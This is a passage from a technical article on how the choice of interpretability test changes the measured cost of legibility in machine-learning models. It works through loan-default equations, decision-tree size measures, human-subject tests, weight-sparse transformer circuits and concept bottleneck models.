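# Operational definitions of "human-understandable" and how they change the measured cost of legibility

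## What has to be fixed before a legibility cost can be measured

In machine learning, legibility is how well specified readers can understand a model or its output, as scored by a specified test. Much of the literature calls this "interpretability" or "explainability". Legibility matters most where someone has to answer for a decision. For example, a lender who turns down an applicant owes them a reason, and an auditor wants to be able to follow it. Requiring legibility can mean using a model that predicts less well than the best one available, and the legibility cost is the size of that loss. Researchers have not agreed on a single test of legibility, and the measured cost depends on which test they use.

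### One loan model, two costs

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) used a dataset of 395,492 loans to fit a model that predicts default. The model is a single equation that multiplies together 42 inputs (such as interest received, last payment and income), each raised to a fitted power. They then simplified the equation in several ways and scored each version as a classifier in its own right. The pruned equation keeps seven inputs and their exponents. The directional rule keeps only whether each of the seven raises or lowers the risk. The scorecard turns each input into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points and flags a loan at 11 points out of 17. The tally gives every condition equal weight and flags a loan when six of the seven hold.

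They measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the loans that default above those that do not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.101 here. They also showed 36 people, mostly from finance and AI research, the four simplified versions of this model and of a second model for fraud, and asked how a stated condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of the answers were right.

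| Version | PR-AUC | Fitted exponents | Correct answers from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 42 | not tested |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 7 | 92–100% |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0 | 92–100% |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0 | 92–100% |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0 | 92–100% |

Suppose that two teams use these figures to report what legibility costs on the loan task. One team counts parts and calls a model legible if it has no fitted exponents. The best version that qualifies is the directional rule, so the team reports a cost of 0.886 − 0.642 = 0.244. The other team tests people and accepts any version on which readers answer at least 90% of the questions correctly. The pruned equation passes, so this team reports a cost of 0.001. Both teams calculate correctly and use the same loans and the same five versions.

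### The score and the cost

The readers' 92–100% is a result for one kind of question, put to one group of people. A legibility score therefore depends on more than the model:

$$S(m) = S(m;\,T, R, t, a)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $T$ the set of tasks that readers do with it, $R$ the readers, $t$ the time they have, and $a$ the aids they may use, such as a chart or a calculator. Changing the tasks, readers, time, or aids can change the score even if the model stays the same.

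*It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 paper by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, reports an experiment on how tasks and aids affect people's understanding of models. The participants, 168 people who work in education and 168 who work in real estate, saw models that predict which students will fail or which houses will sell for at least $645,000. When asked to name the input that mattered most to the model overall, they did worst with a decision tree, often choosing whatever stood at the top of the diagram, though the wording of the question also confused some of them. When asked to anticipate the model's output, they did best with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees and which most researchers class as a black box. Adding a chart of each input's contribution, made by a method called SHAP, helped participants anticipate the forest's output for houses but made them worse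 at it for students.

The measured cost also depends on who the readers are. Lumadjeng and colleagues asked finance staff and AI researchers which version they would prefer to use. The finance staff chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments, and the researchers chose the scorecard or the tally in 72% of theirs. If the test were "the form that most readers would choose", the cost on the loan data would be 0.244 with the finance staff as readers and at least 0.557 with the researchers. The percentages are rough because they come from the stated preferences of 14 and 20 people, pooled over two datasets.

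With the score fixed, the cost is

$$C = \max_{m \in M} A(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in M,\; S(m) \ge \tau} A(m)$$

$M$ is the set of models under consideration and $A(m)$ is the performance of model $m$. The threshold $\tau$ is the score a model must reach to count as legible. The left-hand maximum is the performance of the unconstrained model, the best one built without any legibility requirement. The right-hand maximum is the performance of the best model that reaches $\tau$. If no model reaches $\tau$, $C$ is undefined.

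$M$ and $A$ need to be fixed as carefully as $S$. In the loan example, $M$ held five versions of one equation. Adding a stronger kind of model that failed both tests would raise both teams' costs by the same amount. The choice of $A$ can also change the cost substantially, as in the housing data of Bell and colleagues. Their best black box had an accuracy of 0.89, and their best model of a conventionally interpretable type had an accuracy of 0.88. But assessors have time to inspect only a quarter of the houses, and within the top-ranked quarter the black box had a precision (the share of flagged houses that belonged there) of 0.85, against 0.78 for the other model. With the type of model as the test of legibility, the cost is 0.01 in accuracy and 0.07 in precision.

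Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set out the same structure in terms of error. They write $\mathcal{H}$ for all the classifiers under consideration, $\mathcal{H}_I \subseteq \mathcal{H}$ for those that someone has judged interpretable, and $R^\star$ for the lowest error achievable within a set. Then

$$R^\star(\mathcal{H}) \le R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I)$$

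because the best interpretable classifier is also a member of the larger set. The gap between the two sides is the cost, and it cannot be negative, although an estimate from limited data can be, since a smaller class of models overfits less. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the judgement as a plain yes or no and concede that this leaves no room for people to disagree. Writing $R$ into the score makes room: two groups of readers produce two scores, and possibly two costs.

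Under their framework, two ways of writing the same classifier can also differ in legibility. For example, the rule "these ten conditions all hold, or these other ten do, or these last ten do" can be multiplied out into an equivalent rule with 1,000 clauses. Each clause has the form "at least one of these three holds", and all of them must be true. Both versions give the same outputs and have the same $A$, but few readers would get through the long one. The $m$ in the formula therefore has to stand for a model as written down, not only for the function it computes.

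Requiring legibility can also increase computing time, which $C$ does not include. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm learns good rules in the short form above, but one exists for the long form. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm that searches for small, provably optimal decision trees took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary method.

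### Trees, rule lists and additive models

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. To get a prediction, a reader starts at the top, answers a question such as "is income above 40,000?", and follows the matching branch to the next question until they reach a leaf, which holds the prediction. The usual algorithms build a tree by repeatedly splitting the training data into groups with similar outcomes. Large collections of trees predict better than a small tree, but they don't fit on a page as a small tree does. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) puts the number of rules needed to write out 500 six-level trees at 32,000.

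A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements with a default at the end, and the first statement whose condition holds gives the prediction. A rule set has no order, so several rules may apply to one case and the model needs a way to combine them, such as a vote. Any tree can be converted into rules, one for each leaf, but a tree of limited depth cannot express every rule set. Opinions differ on whether trees or rule sets are easier to read. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) favours trees because they need no vote, while *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) favours rule sets because they can describe more in a smaller model.

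An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

A reader can plot the curve for age and see how age affects the prediction without looking at any other input. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A widely used modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns flexible curves and may add a few terms that combine two inputs.

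### Raising the threshold and switching the test

Suppose the test stays the same and the threshold rises from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. Every model that scores at least $\tau'$ also scores at least $\tau$, so raising the threshold can remove models from the passing set but cannot add any. The best performance among passing models therefore cannot rise, and the legibility cost cannot fall. The cost stays the same until the best-performing model in the set no longer passes, and then it jumps.

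Two different tests may each pass models that the other rejects, so switching between them can raise or lower the measured cost. Suppose one decision tree is balanced, with six questions on every path and 64 leaves. Another is lopsided, with 13 leaves and up to 12 questions in a row, any of which can settle the case. A limit of 20 leaves admits only the lopsided tree, while a limit of eight questions on any path admits only the balanced one. Suppose also that the unconstrained model has an accuracy of 0.92, the balanced tree 0.90 and the lopsided tree 0.86, and that no other model passes either test. Switching from the limit on leaves to the limit on questions then lowers the cost from 0.06 to 0.02. If the lopsided tree were the more accurate one, the same switch would raise the cost.

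Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, found this kind of disagreement in trained models. They built hundreds of trees per dataset and ranked them by four structural proxies, which are computed from the model without human subjects: the number of nodes, the number of inputs used, the average path length and the average number of distinct inputs on a path. The best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. They then had machine-learning researchers work out the trees' predictions by hand and searched for the trees that took the least time. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths on mushroom data, and at trees with few inputs on census data.

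That is good evidence that the most legible model depends on the test, but weaker evidence about the cost of legibility. Lage and colleagues kept only trees above an accuracy cut-off. For the mushroom data, the cut-off was 0.95 and a perfect score was possible, so changing the proxy could move the cost by at most about 0.05. For the census data, the cut-off was 0.80 and the best trees reached 0.83, so the most it could move was about 0.03.

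### Who takes the test, and how long they get

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability into three levels by how close they come to actual use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by other people.

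A human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay readers can take part. In forward simulation, readers see an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual prediction, they predict how the output will change when the input changes; Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the reverse, in which readers say what must change in the input to produce a desired output. Readers may also choose the better of two explanations. The question Lumadjeng and colleagues asked their readers is human-grounded in this sense.

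A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher instead computes a structural proxy for understandability, as the exponent-counting team did. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy or the class of model.

Researchers seldom run those experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. A keyword search misses some of these studies, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets using structural proxies for legibility, such as tree size. They did not try to score legibility across different kinds of model because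 they knew of no objective way to do it. A cost measured with a proxy equals the cost for human readers only if the best model that passes the proxy performs as well as the best model that passes a test with people.

The best-known definition of a legible model includes a human reader and a time limit. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is wide for anyone calculating a cost, since a tree that takes ten minutes to trace fails under a one-minute limit and passes under a one-hour limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that the right limit depends on the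 use, since a decision at a hospital bedside allows little time, while a scientist may have days.

Lipton also concludes that no type of model is inherently legible, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simulatability, he adds, may have two versions, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction. The two limits on trees above differ in the same way.

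The definition does not settle how to score the reader's attempt. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no specific protocol. Earlier researchers had measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output, while this study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The same readers could pass under one scoring method and fail under the other.

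### Model, explanation, output

In a legibility test, the reader may be looking at a whole model, an explanation of a model, or a model's output. The loan tally is a whole model, because the seven conditions on the page are the ones that flag the loan. Requiring readers to understand the whole model limits which models a lender may use, and $C$ measures the effect of that limit.

An explanation is separate from the model it explains. It can be a chart, a text or a small stand-in model that imitates a large one after training. Lipton observes that explaining an opaque model afterwards sacrifices no predictive performance, and *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adds that many such techniques don't restrict the choice of model. If the only requirement is that readers understand some explanation, the unconstrained model stays in use and $C$ is zero. Stand-ins can differ greatly in size. In simulations,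 *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compared methods for imitating a random forest and found that one needed three or four decisions where another reached 671. Using the small stand-in to explain the forest doesn't affect the forest's accuracy, but replacing the forest with it may change how accurate the predictions are.

For an explanation, the loss to measure is disagreement with the model it explains. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two models rank all cases in the same order. On a credit-card dataset, the directional rule had a PR-AUC of 0.381, against 0.380 for the full equation, so replacing the equation with the rule lost no PR-AUC. But the rule's τ was 0.744, so, ignoring ties, it put about one pair of borrowers in eight in the opposite order from the equation. Someone who used the rule to explain the equation's decisions would often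 be wrong. Neither loss can be calculated from the other. On fraud data, the scorecard had a τ of 0.670 and lost almost half its PR-AUC, while on the loan data the directional rule had a lower τ, 0.568, and lost little more than a quarter.

An explanation test can still restrict the choice of model if it includes a condition. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of accepting only classifiers that a simple model can approximate well. Some accurate models then fail the test, so the legibility cost may be above zero.

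The forest in the experiment by Bell and colleagues shows how easily the objects can be confused. Participants anticipated its output about as well as that of the tree and the linear model, and the difference between black boxes and interpretable models was not statistically significant. But they had seen only a summary of the forest's purpose and most important inputs, not its trees. The forest would fail Lipton's definition, since nobody can step through that many trees in reasonable time. The evidence is also thin, because each participant anticipated one yes-or-no output per model, and guessing gets half of those right on average. It supports the claim that people can predict a forest's output from a summary, but not the claim that the forest is legible as a whole model at no cost.

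An output such as a proof, a program or a worked solution is legible if readers can tell whether it is correct. This has little to do with whether they understand the system that produced it. A student can check a ten-line proof written by a language model far too large to simulate, but the loan tally, which anyone can simulate, outputs only "default", which gives readers nothing to check. A language model trained to write checkable solutions may get fewer of them right, a loss known as the legibility tax. To measure it, $S$ has to score readers on both correct and incorrect solutions, and $A$ has to be the share of problems solved. The accuracy a lender loses by switching to a tally can't be used to estimate this tax, because that loss comes from restricting the form of the model, while the language model keeps its form and changes only what it writes.

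## Counting parts: sparsity, rules and operations

The quickest way to score a model's legibility is to count its parts. This doesn't require recruiting readers, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number. The assumption is that each extra coefficient, rule or question gives a reader more to keep track of.

### What to count

The usual count for a linear model is the number of nonzero coefficients, since a reader can ignore any input whose coefficient is zero. Fitting methods often leave tiny coefficients that make no practical difference, so someone has to decide when to ignore those too. Billa and colleagues treat any coefficient smaller than 0.000001 in absolute value as zero. Whether a coefficient falls below that threshold depends on the input's units. A coefficient of 0.0000005 per dollar of income counts as zero, but the same coefficient expressed per thousand dollars is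 0.0005 and does not. Billa and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the numerical inputs before fitting the model.

There is more to count in a tree. Suppose a lender has two trees. Tree A uses only income and debt, and has three full levels of questions, so every applicant goes through three questions. Tree B is a chain of four questions about income, debt, age and years in work. Half of the applicants who reach each of the first three questions get their prediction there, and the rest move on to the next question.

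| Measure | How to compute it | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Count the different inputs anywhere in the tree | 2 | 4 |
| Splits | Count the questions | 7 | 4 |
| Leaves, or rules | Count the end points | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes | Add splits and leaves | 15 | 9 |
| Depth | Count the questions on the longest path | 3 | 4 |
| Average path length | Average the number of questions per applicant | 3 | 1.9 |

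Tree A is smaller by inputs and depth, and Tree B is smaller by every other measure. Counting splits, leaves or nodes gives the same order, because each yes-or-no split adds one leaf and two nodes. The average path length depends on the applicants as well as the tree. If 90% of them reached Tree B's last question, Tree B's average path length would be at least 3.7, and Tree A would be smaller on that measure too.

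The count also depends on how the model is written. Tree B has four conditions and a default as a rule list, but 14 conditions across five rules if each rule has to stand alone, because the later rules must repeat the earlier conditions. Researchers can instead count the arithmetic steps and comparisons in one prediction, and some have compared this count with people's success at tracing models by hand.

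### Building the count into training

A computer can count the parts of every candidate model, so a training algorithm can look for models that are both accurate and small. LASSO, a widely used form of linear regression, adds a penalty to the error in proportion to the total size of the coefficients:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of input $j$. Raising $\lambda$ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero. Tree algorithms can similarly limit depth or penalize each leaf.

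The benchmark by Billa and colleagues involved more than 700,000 training runs, too many models for any panel of readers to score, so a computer had to do it. A count is also the same for every research group, so two groups can compare their results without having to match their participants.

A model with few parts can still be hard to understand, because counting the parts doesn't measure what they mean. A reader may find three obscure inputs harder than six familiar ones. Counts also can't rank different kinds of model by legibility, because nobody has established how many coefficients are as hard to understand as one tree node.

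### Tracing a cost curve

One size limit gives one legibility cost. To see how the cost depends on the limit, a researcher can find the best model at each size and plot the errors. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the problem as

$$\min_{m \in M} c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(m) \le \ell$$

where $c(m)$ is the model's error, $L(m)$ its size and $\ell$ the limit. Solving it for each value of $\ell$ traces the curve.

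Their smallest example estimates a child's age from height and weight, both standardised. The best linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. With only one coefficient, the best model uses height and has an error of 0.42. With none, the error is 2.04. A limit of two coefficients therefore adds no error, a limit of one adds 0.17, and a limit of zero adds 1.79.

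Many fitting methods add a penalty for each part and vary the penalty, instead of setting a limit on the number of parts. Bertsimas and colleagues note that this can miss points on the curve. Suppose the best models with zero, one and two parts have errors of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10. The one-part model beats the zero-part model only if the penalty per part is below 0.02, and beats the two-part model only if the penalty is above 0.18. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the method never selects the one-part model, even though it is the best choice for readers who can manage only one part.

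A count also cannot distinguish between two models of the same size. Bertsimas and colleagues built two trees that classify two species of iris by their petals. Both have three splits and a depth of two, and both misclassify two flowers out of 50. In one tree, the first split separates the species well, while in the other it leaves a high error that the later splits correct.

To capture this difference, they treat a model as something that a reader builds up in steps, such as adding a split or changing one coefficient. They then add up the errors of the intermediate models $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_K$, where $m_K$ is the finished model $m$:

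$$L_\gamma(m) = \min_{\text{paths to } m} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k)$$

A lower score means a more legible model. When $\gamma$ is very large, the score favours the model with the fewest steps, as an ordinary count does. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the early steps carry the most weight, and the score favours models in which each step is the best available improvement.

In the example of children's ages with $\gamma = 1$, entering the height coefficient first gives errors of 1.13 and then 0.25, a total of 1.38. Entering the weight coefficient first gives 4.74 and then 0.25, a total of 4.99, because a model with only that coefficient wrongly predicts that heavier children are younger, which makes its error large. A third path sets the height coefficient to 1.70, enters the weight coefficient, then raises the height coefficient to 2.12. Its errors total about 1.28, the lowest of the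 three, so the longest path counts as the most legible.

The cost curve changes with $\gamma$, even when the data and the available models stay the same. At $\gamma = 10$, the curve for this example falls into three almost separate pieces, one for each number of coefficients. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it favours models that take many small steps. Bertsimas and colleagues did not test whether an accurate first step helps readers, so they have no evidence from readers for preferring one value of $\gamma$ to another.

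They also used the method to update an existing model of school test scores in California. The old model used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model. Four changes brought the error down to 0.097: adding the district's average income, reducing the lunch coefficient, adding the share of English learners and adding spending per student. The first change prepared for the later ones but did not reduce the error itself, so an algorithm that picked the largest improvement at every step would not have chosen it.

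The curve's accuracy depends on the search used to produce it. For a dataset with 100 rows and six inputs, an exact solver took about five seconds to find the best ten-step path, and an approximate method found the same one in 0.02 seconds. Exact solutions become impractical for larger problems, and if an approximate search misses the best small model, the measured legibility cost is too high.

### When a size limit must cost accuracy

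The legibility cost compares the best possible models in two sets, but a researcher sees only the models that an algorithm has learned from limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues split a learned model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the permitted set can reach. The estimation error is the learned model's additional error, which arises because the algorithm has fitted chance patterns in the training sample.

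A size limit can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error. Suppose the best large model has an error of 0.08 and the best small one 0.10. With 500 training cases, overfitting might add 0.05 to the large model's error and 0.01 to the small one's, so the small model has the lower total error, 0.11 compared with 0.13. With 500,000 cases, overfitting adds almost nothing to either, and the small model's error is about 0.02 higher.

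How much data is enough depends on how flexible the set of models is. Dziugaite and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that models in the set can label in every possible way. With $n$ training cases, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimation error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

A size limit must therefore reduce accuracy when $n$ is far larger than the VC dimension of the full set and no small model is nearly as accurate as the best large one. With less data, the limit may lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it.

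A smaller set of models does not always overfit less, either. If a set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to $d/n$ rather than $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 cases and constants ignored, the bound on this error is 0.01 for a large set with $d = 100$ and a nearly perfect model, but 0.02 for a small set with $d = 4$ and no such model.

The analysis also assumes that the judgement of what counts as legible does not depend on the training data. It does not apply if someone fits trees of many sizes and then sets the limit at the size that fitted best. The limit can be set using held-out data.

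Whether a limit raises the approximation error much depends on whether some small model does nearly as well as the best large one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to think that one often does. Within a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, they collect every model whose training error $\hat{L}$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

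Here $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error. This collection is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the set.

If many different models are almost equally accurate (a large Rashomon set), some of them may well be simple. This inference requires simple models to be spread through the class, so that most complex models have a simple one nearby. Otherwise, even a large Rashomon set could lie in a region with no simple models. Semenova and colleagues' proof that a simple, accurate model exists therefore depends on assumptions about how closely the simpler class can approximate the larger one.

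Measuring a Rashomon set directly is usually difficult, but one suggested sign that it is large is that several standard methods reach similar accuracy on the same data without overfitting. A search for a small model is then more likely to be worthwhile. This check is useful because finding the best sparse tree or rule list can be computationally very hard, while running a handful of standard methods is easy.

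They also looked at what happens as a class of models grows, for example by allowing deeper trees. At first the lowest training error falls while the Rashomon ratio stays about the same or rises. Later the error levels off and the ratio falls. They found this pattern in all 52 datasets they tried, and the turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. Allowing deeper trees cannot raise the lowest training error, so part of the pattern is guaranteed. It is more informative that the error levels off while the class is still growing, because this means the last increases in size add little accuracy.

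*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links this to noise in the data. If two applicants with identical files have different outcomes, no model given only the files, however large, can predict both correctly. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio for trees and linear models fell as model complexity increased. The paper advises that anyone who suspects noise can expect simpler models to do well, even without knowing how much noise there is. Small models are therefore better candidates for predicting loan outcomes and school results than for problems in which the inputs fully determine the answer.

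### Small models on 216 datasets

The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues measures how much predictive performance small models lose in practice. It covers 137 tasks in which models predict a number and 79 in which they predict a yes-or-no outcome. It compares models of different sizes only within the same family.

Among linear models, LASSO used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Adding squares and products of the inputs improved accuracy but greatly increased the number of terms. Among trees, the slow algorithm that searches for optimal small trees produced trees with far fewer nodes than the usual algorithm did. The usual algorithm was only slightly more accurate.

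The measured cost of legibility can be low within one family of models but high overall. On the tasks that predict a number, linear models did worse than Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The measured cost of dropping coefficients is therefore almost zero relative to the best linear model, but higher relative to either of those methods.

On the yes-or-no tasks, the methods' scores overlapped heavily, apart from a small lead for Explainable Boosting Machines and poor results for one simple probabilistic method. This resembles the sign Semenova and colleagues recommend looking for, and it is consistent with the small trees' good results. But the benchmark included no black-box models and capped the ordinary trees at a depth of six. Its results therefore show how much performance is lost when a fairly small model is made smaller, not the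 full loss relative to an unconstrained model.

Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets but less well relative to other methods on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short at every dataset size, and more search time did not help. Billa and colleagues suspect that its strict preference for short formulas limited its performance. This would be expected from the analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues, because more data reduces overfitting in larger models, so limiting model size helps less.

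### Counting edges in a transformer

Language models have too many weights for anyone to read in full, so researchers count only the parts that a model needs for one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models they trained on Python code. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but almost all of their weights are zero.

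After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. All the weights were in use at first, and the fraction kept then fell steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many channels. The researchers exempted one table of weights, which relates each token (a word or piece of code) to the token that follows it, because they considered its meaning simple.

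They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close one bracket or two, depending on how deeply a list is nested. In a third, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The algorithm deleted nodes by freezing their activations at their averages over the training data. Nodes are individual neurons, channels in the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the stream of information that runs through the model. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right continuation. The remaining nodes and connections form a circuit.

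Every non-zero weight that connects two nodes in a circuit is an edge. The legibility score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, and a lower score is better. The geometric mean limits the influence of very large circuits. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one, whose weights are not forced to zero. The two predicted code about equally well overall, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers deleted only the nodes in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

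This comparison holds performance equal and measures the extra computing power that legibility requires. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. A comparison at equal computing power would instead measure how much worse the sparse models perform.

Gao and colleagues also found that, with the total number of weights fixed (including zeros), allowing fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the models wider improved this trade-off throughout, giving smaller circuits and better predictions for the same number of non-zero weights. Compared with the same unconstrained model, larger sparse models therefore lose less predictive performance at a given circuit size. How far this continues is uncertain, because the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens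 of millions of non-zero weights.

They describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability" and also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took roughly one researcher-day each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to select the closing one.

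The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and treats a high average as a nested list. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a low edge count.

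We can't tell from the three circuits whether edge counts predict how long a reader needs. The researchers chose the circuits for their apparent simplicity and recorded only a rough time for each. They also tidied them by hand, removing leftover nodes and, for the brackets, simplifying redundant parts. A circuit's edges also cover only one task, so anyone who wanted to know everything its parts do would have to trace many more. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such edges in total.

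As another structural proxy for legibility, Gao and colleagues measured how much a circuit's performance suffered when they replaced each node's activation with a switch between two values. If performance suffers little, a reader only has to explain when a node is on, not how strongly. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing more non-zero weights generally improved this score, although the results were very noisy. It also made the circuits larger, so a stricter limit on non-zero weights can make a model more legible by one measure and less legible by another.

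### Checking the counts against readers

One way to choose between counts that disagree is to see which best matches readers' performance. Lage and colleagues' search for the trees that people could trace fastest allows that comparison. They scored each tree by subtracting the average response time from a fixed maximum, so faster answers gave a higher score.

They had 500 trees for each dataset, too many to test them all on people, so they tested one tree at a time and used the results to estimate response times for trees that relied on similar inputs. They then picked a tree with a low estimated time, a very uncertain estimate, or both. Over ten rounds, with eight questions per tree, response times fell to about the level of the best trees by the four size measures. The search did not use any of those measures, yet it ended at trees that were small by different measures on the mushroom and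 census data.

Anyone who used one size measure for both datasets would therefore have chosen badly for at least one of them. In a simulation in the same study, Lage and colleagues treated one size measure as the true measure of legibility and then tried to find the best model by other means. Calculating the right measure on a small sample of cases could work better than calculating a wrong one exactly. By the same reasoning, a short test with real readers may be a better guide than an exact count of the wrong property.

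The match between datasets and measures is less certain than the fall in response times. Lage and colleagues ran the search with people only once for each dataset, so another run might have ended at a different kind of tree. Participants also saw only the inputs that appeared in the tree, so trees with fewer inputs came with a shorter list to read. This may have favoured the measure that counts inputs. Practice probably does not explain the faster answers, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

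Each participant tested every tree in a run. In a pilot with online workers, response times varied so much between people that the search was not worthwhile. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model. They also cite an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees, which a strict size limit would have ruled out.

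## Restricting what a model may use: named concepts and monotone effects

Limiting a model's size does not constrain what its parts mean, so a legibility requirement can instead restrict what the model may use. It can require the model to base its output on concepts that people have named, or it can fix the direction in which each input may move the output.

### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. The first step, $g$, takes an input such as an X-ray and scores every concept on a fixed list, for example "bone spurs". The second step, $f$, sees only those scores and calculates the output from them:

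$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Researchers had built such models for particular tasks since at least 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, named them and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into one. One layer gets one unit for each concept, and training pushes each unit to match its concept. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as outcomes. In return, a reader can see which concepts led to a prediction, correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes.

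Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two steps. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\text{output error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

so a small $\lambda$ lets the model bend the concepts if that improves the output.

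They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists already use for grading. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They also trained two networks without the concept restriction, one of which learned to predict the concepts as a side task.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Share of birds misidentified |
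|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the birds, the best bottleneck's error is 0.024 higher than the standard network's. But the unconstrained model here is the network in the last row, and the best bottleneck's error is 0.037 higher than that network's. If only the independent bottleneck counts as legible, on the grounds that its second step learned from true concepts, the difference is 0.078. On the knees, the best bottleneck has a lower error than both networks, although its lead of 0.007 over the better one is within the variation between training runs.

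These figures are for models used without human correction. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the concept scores, accuracy rose well above that of the standard network. The effect on accuracy would therefore differ between a hospital that plans to have radiologists check the scores and one that does not.

### The choice of vocabulary

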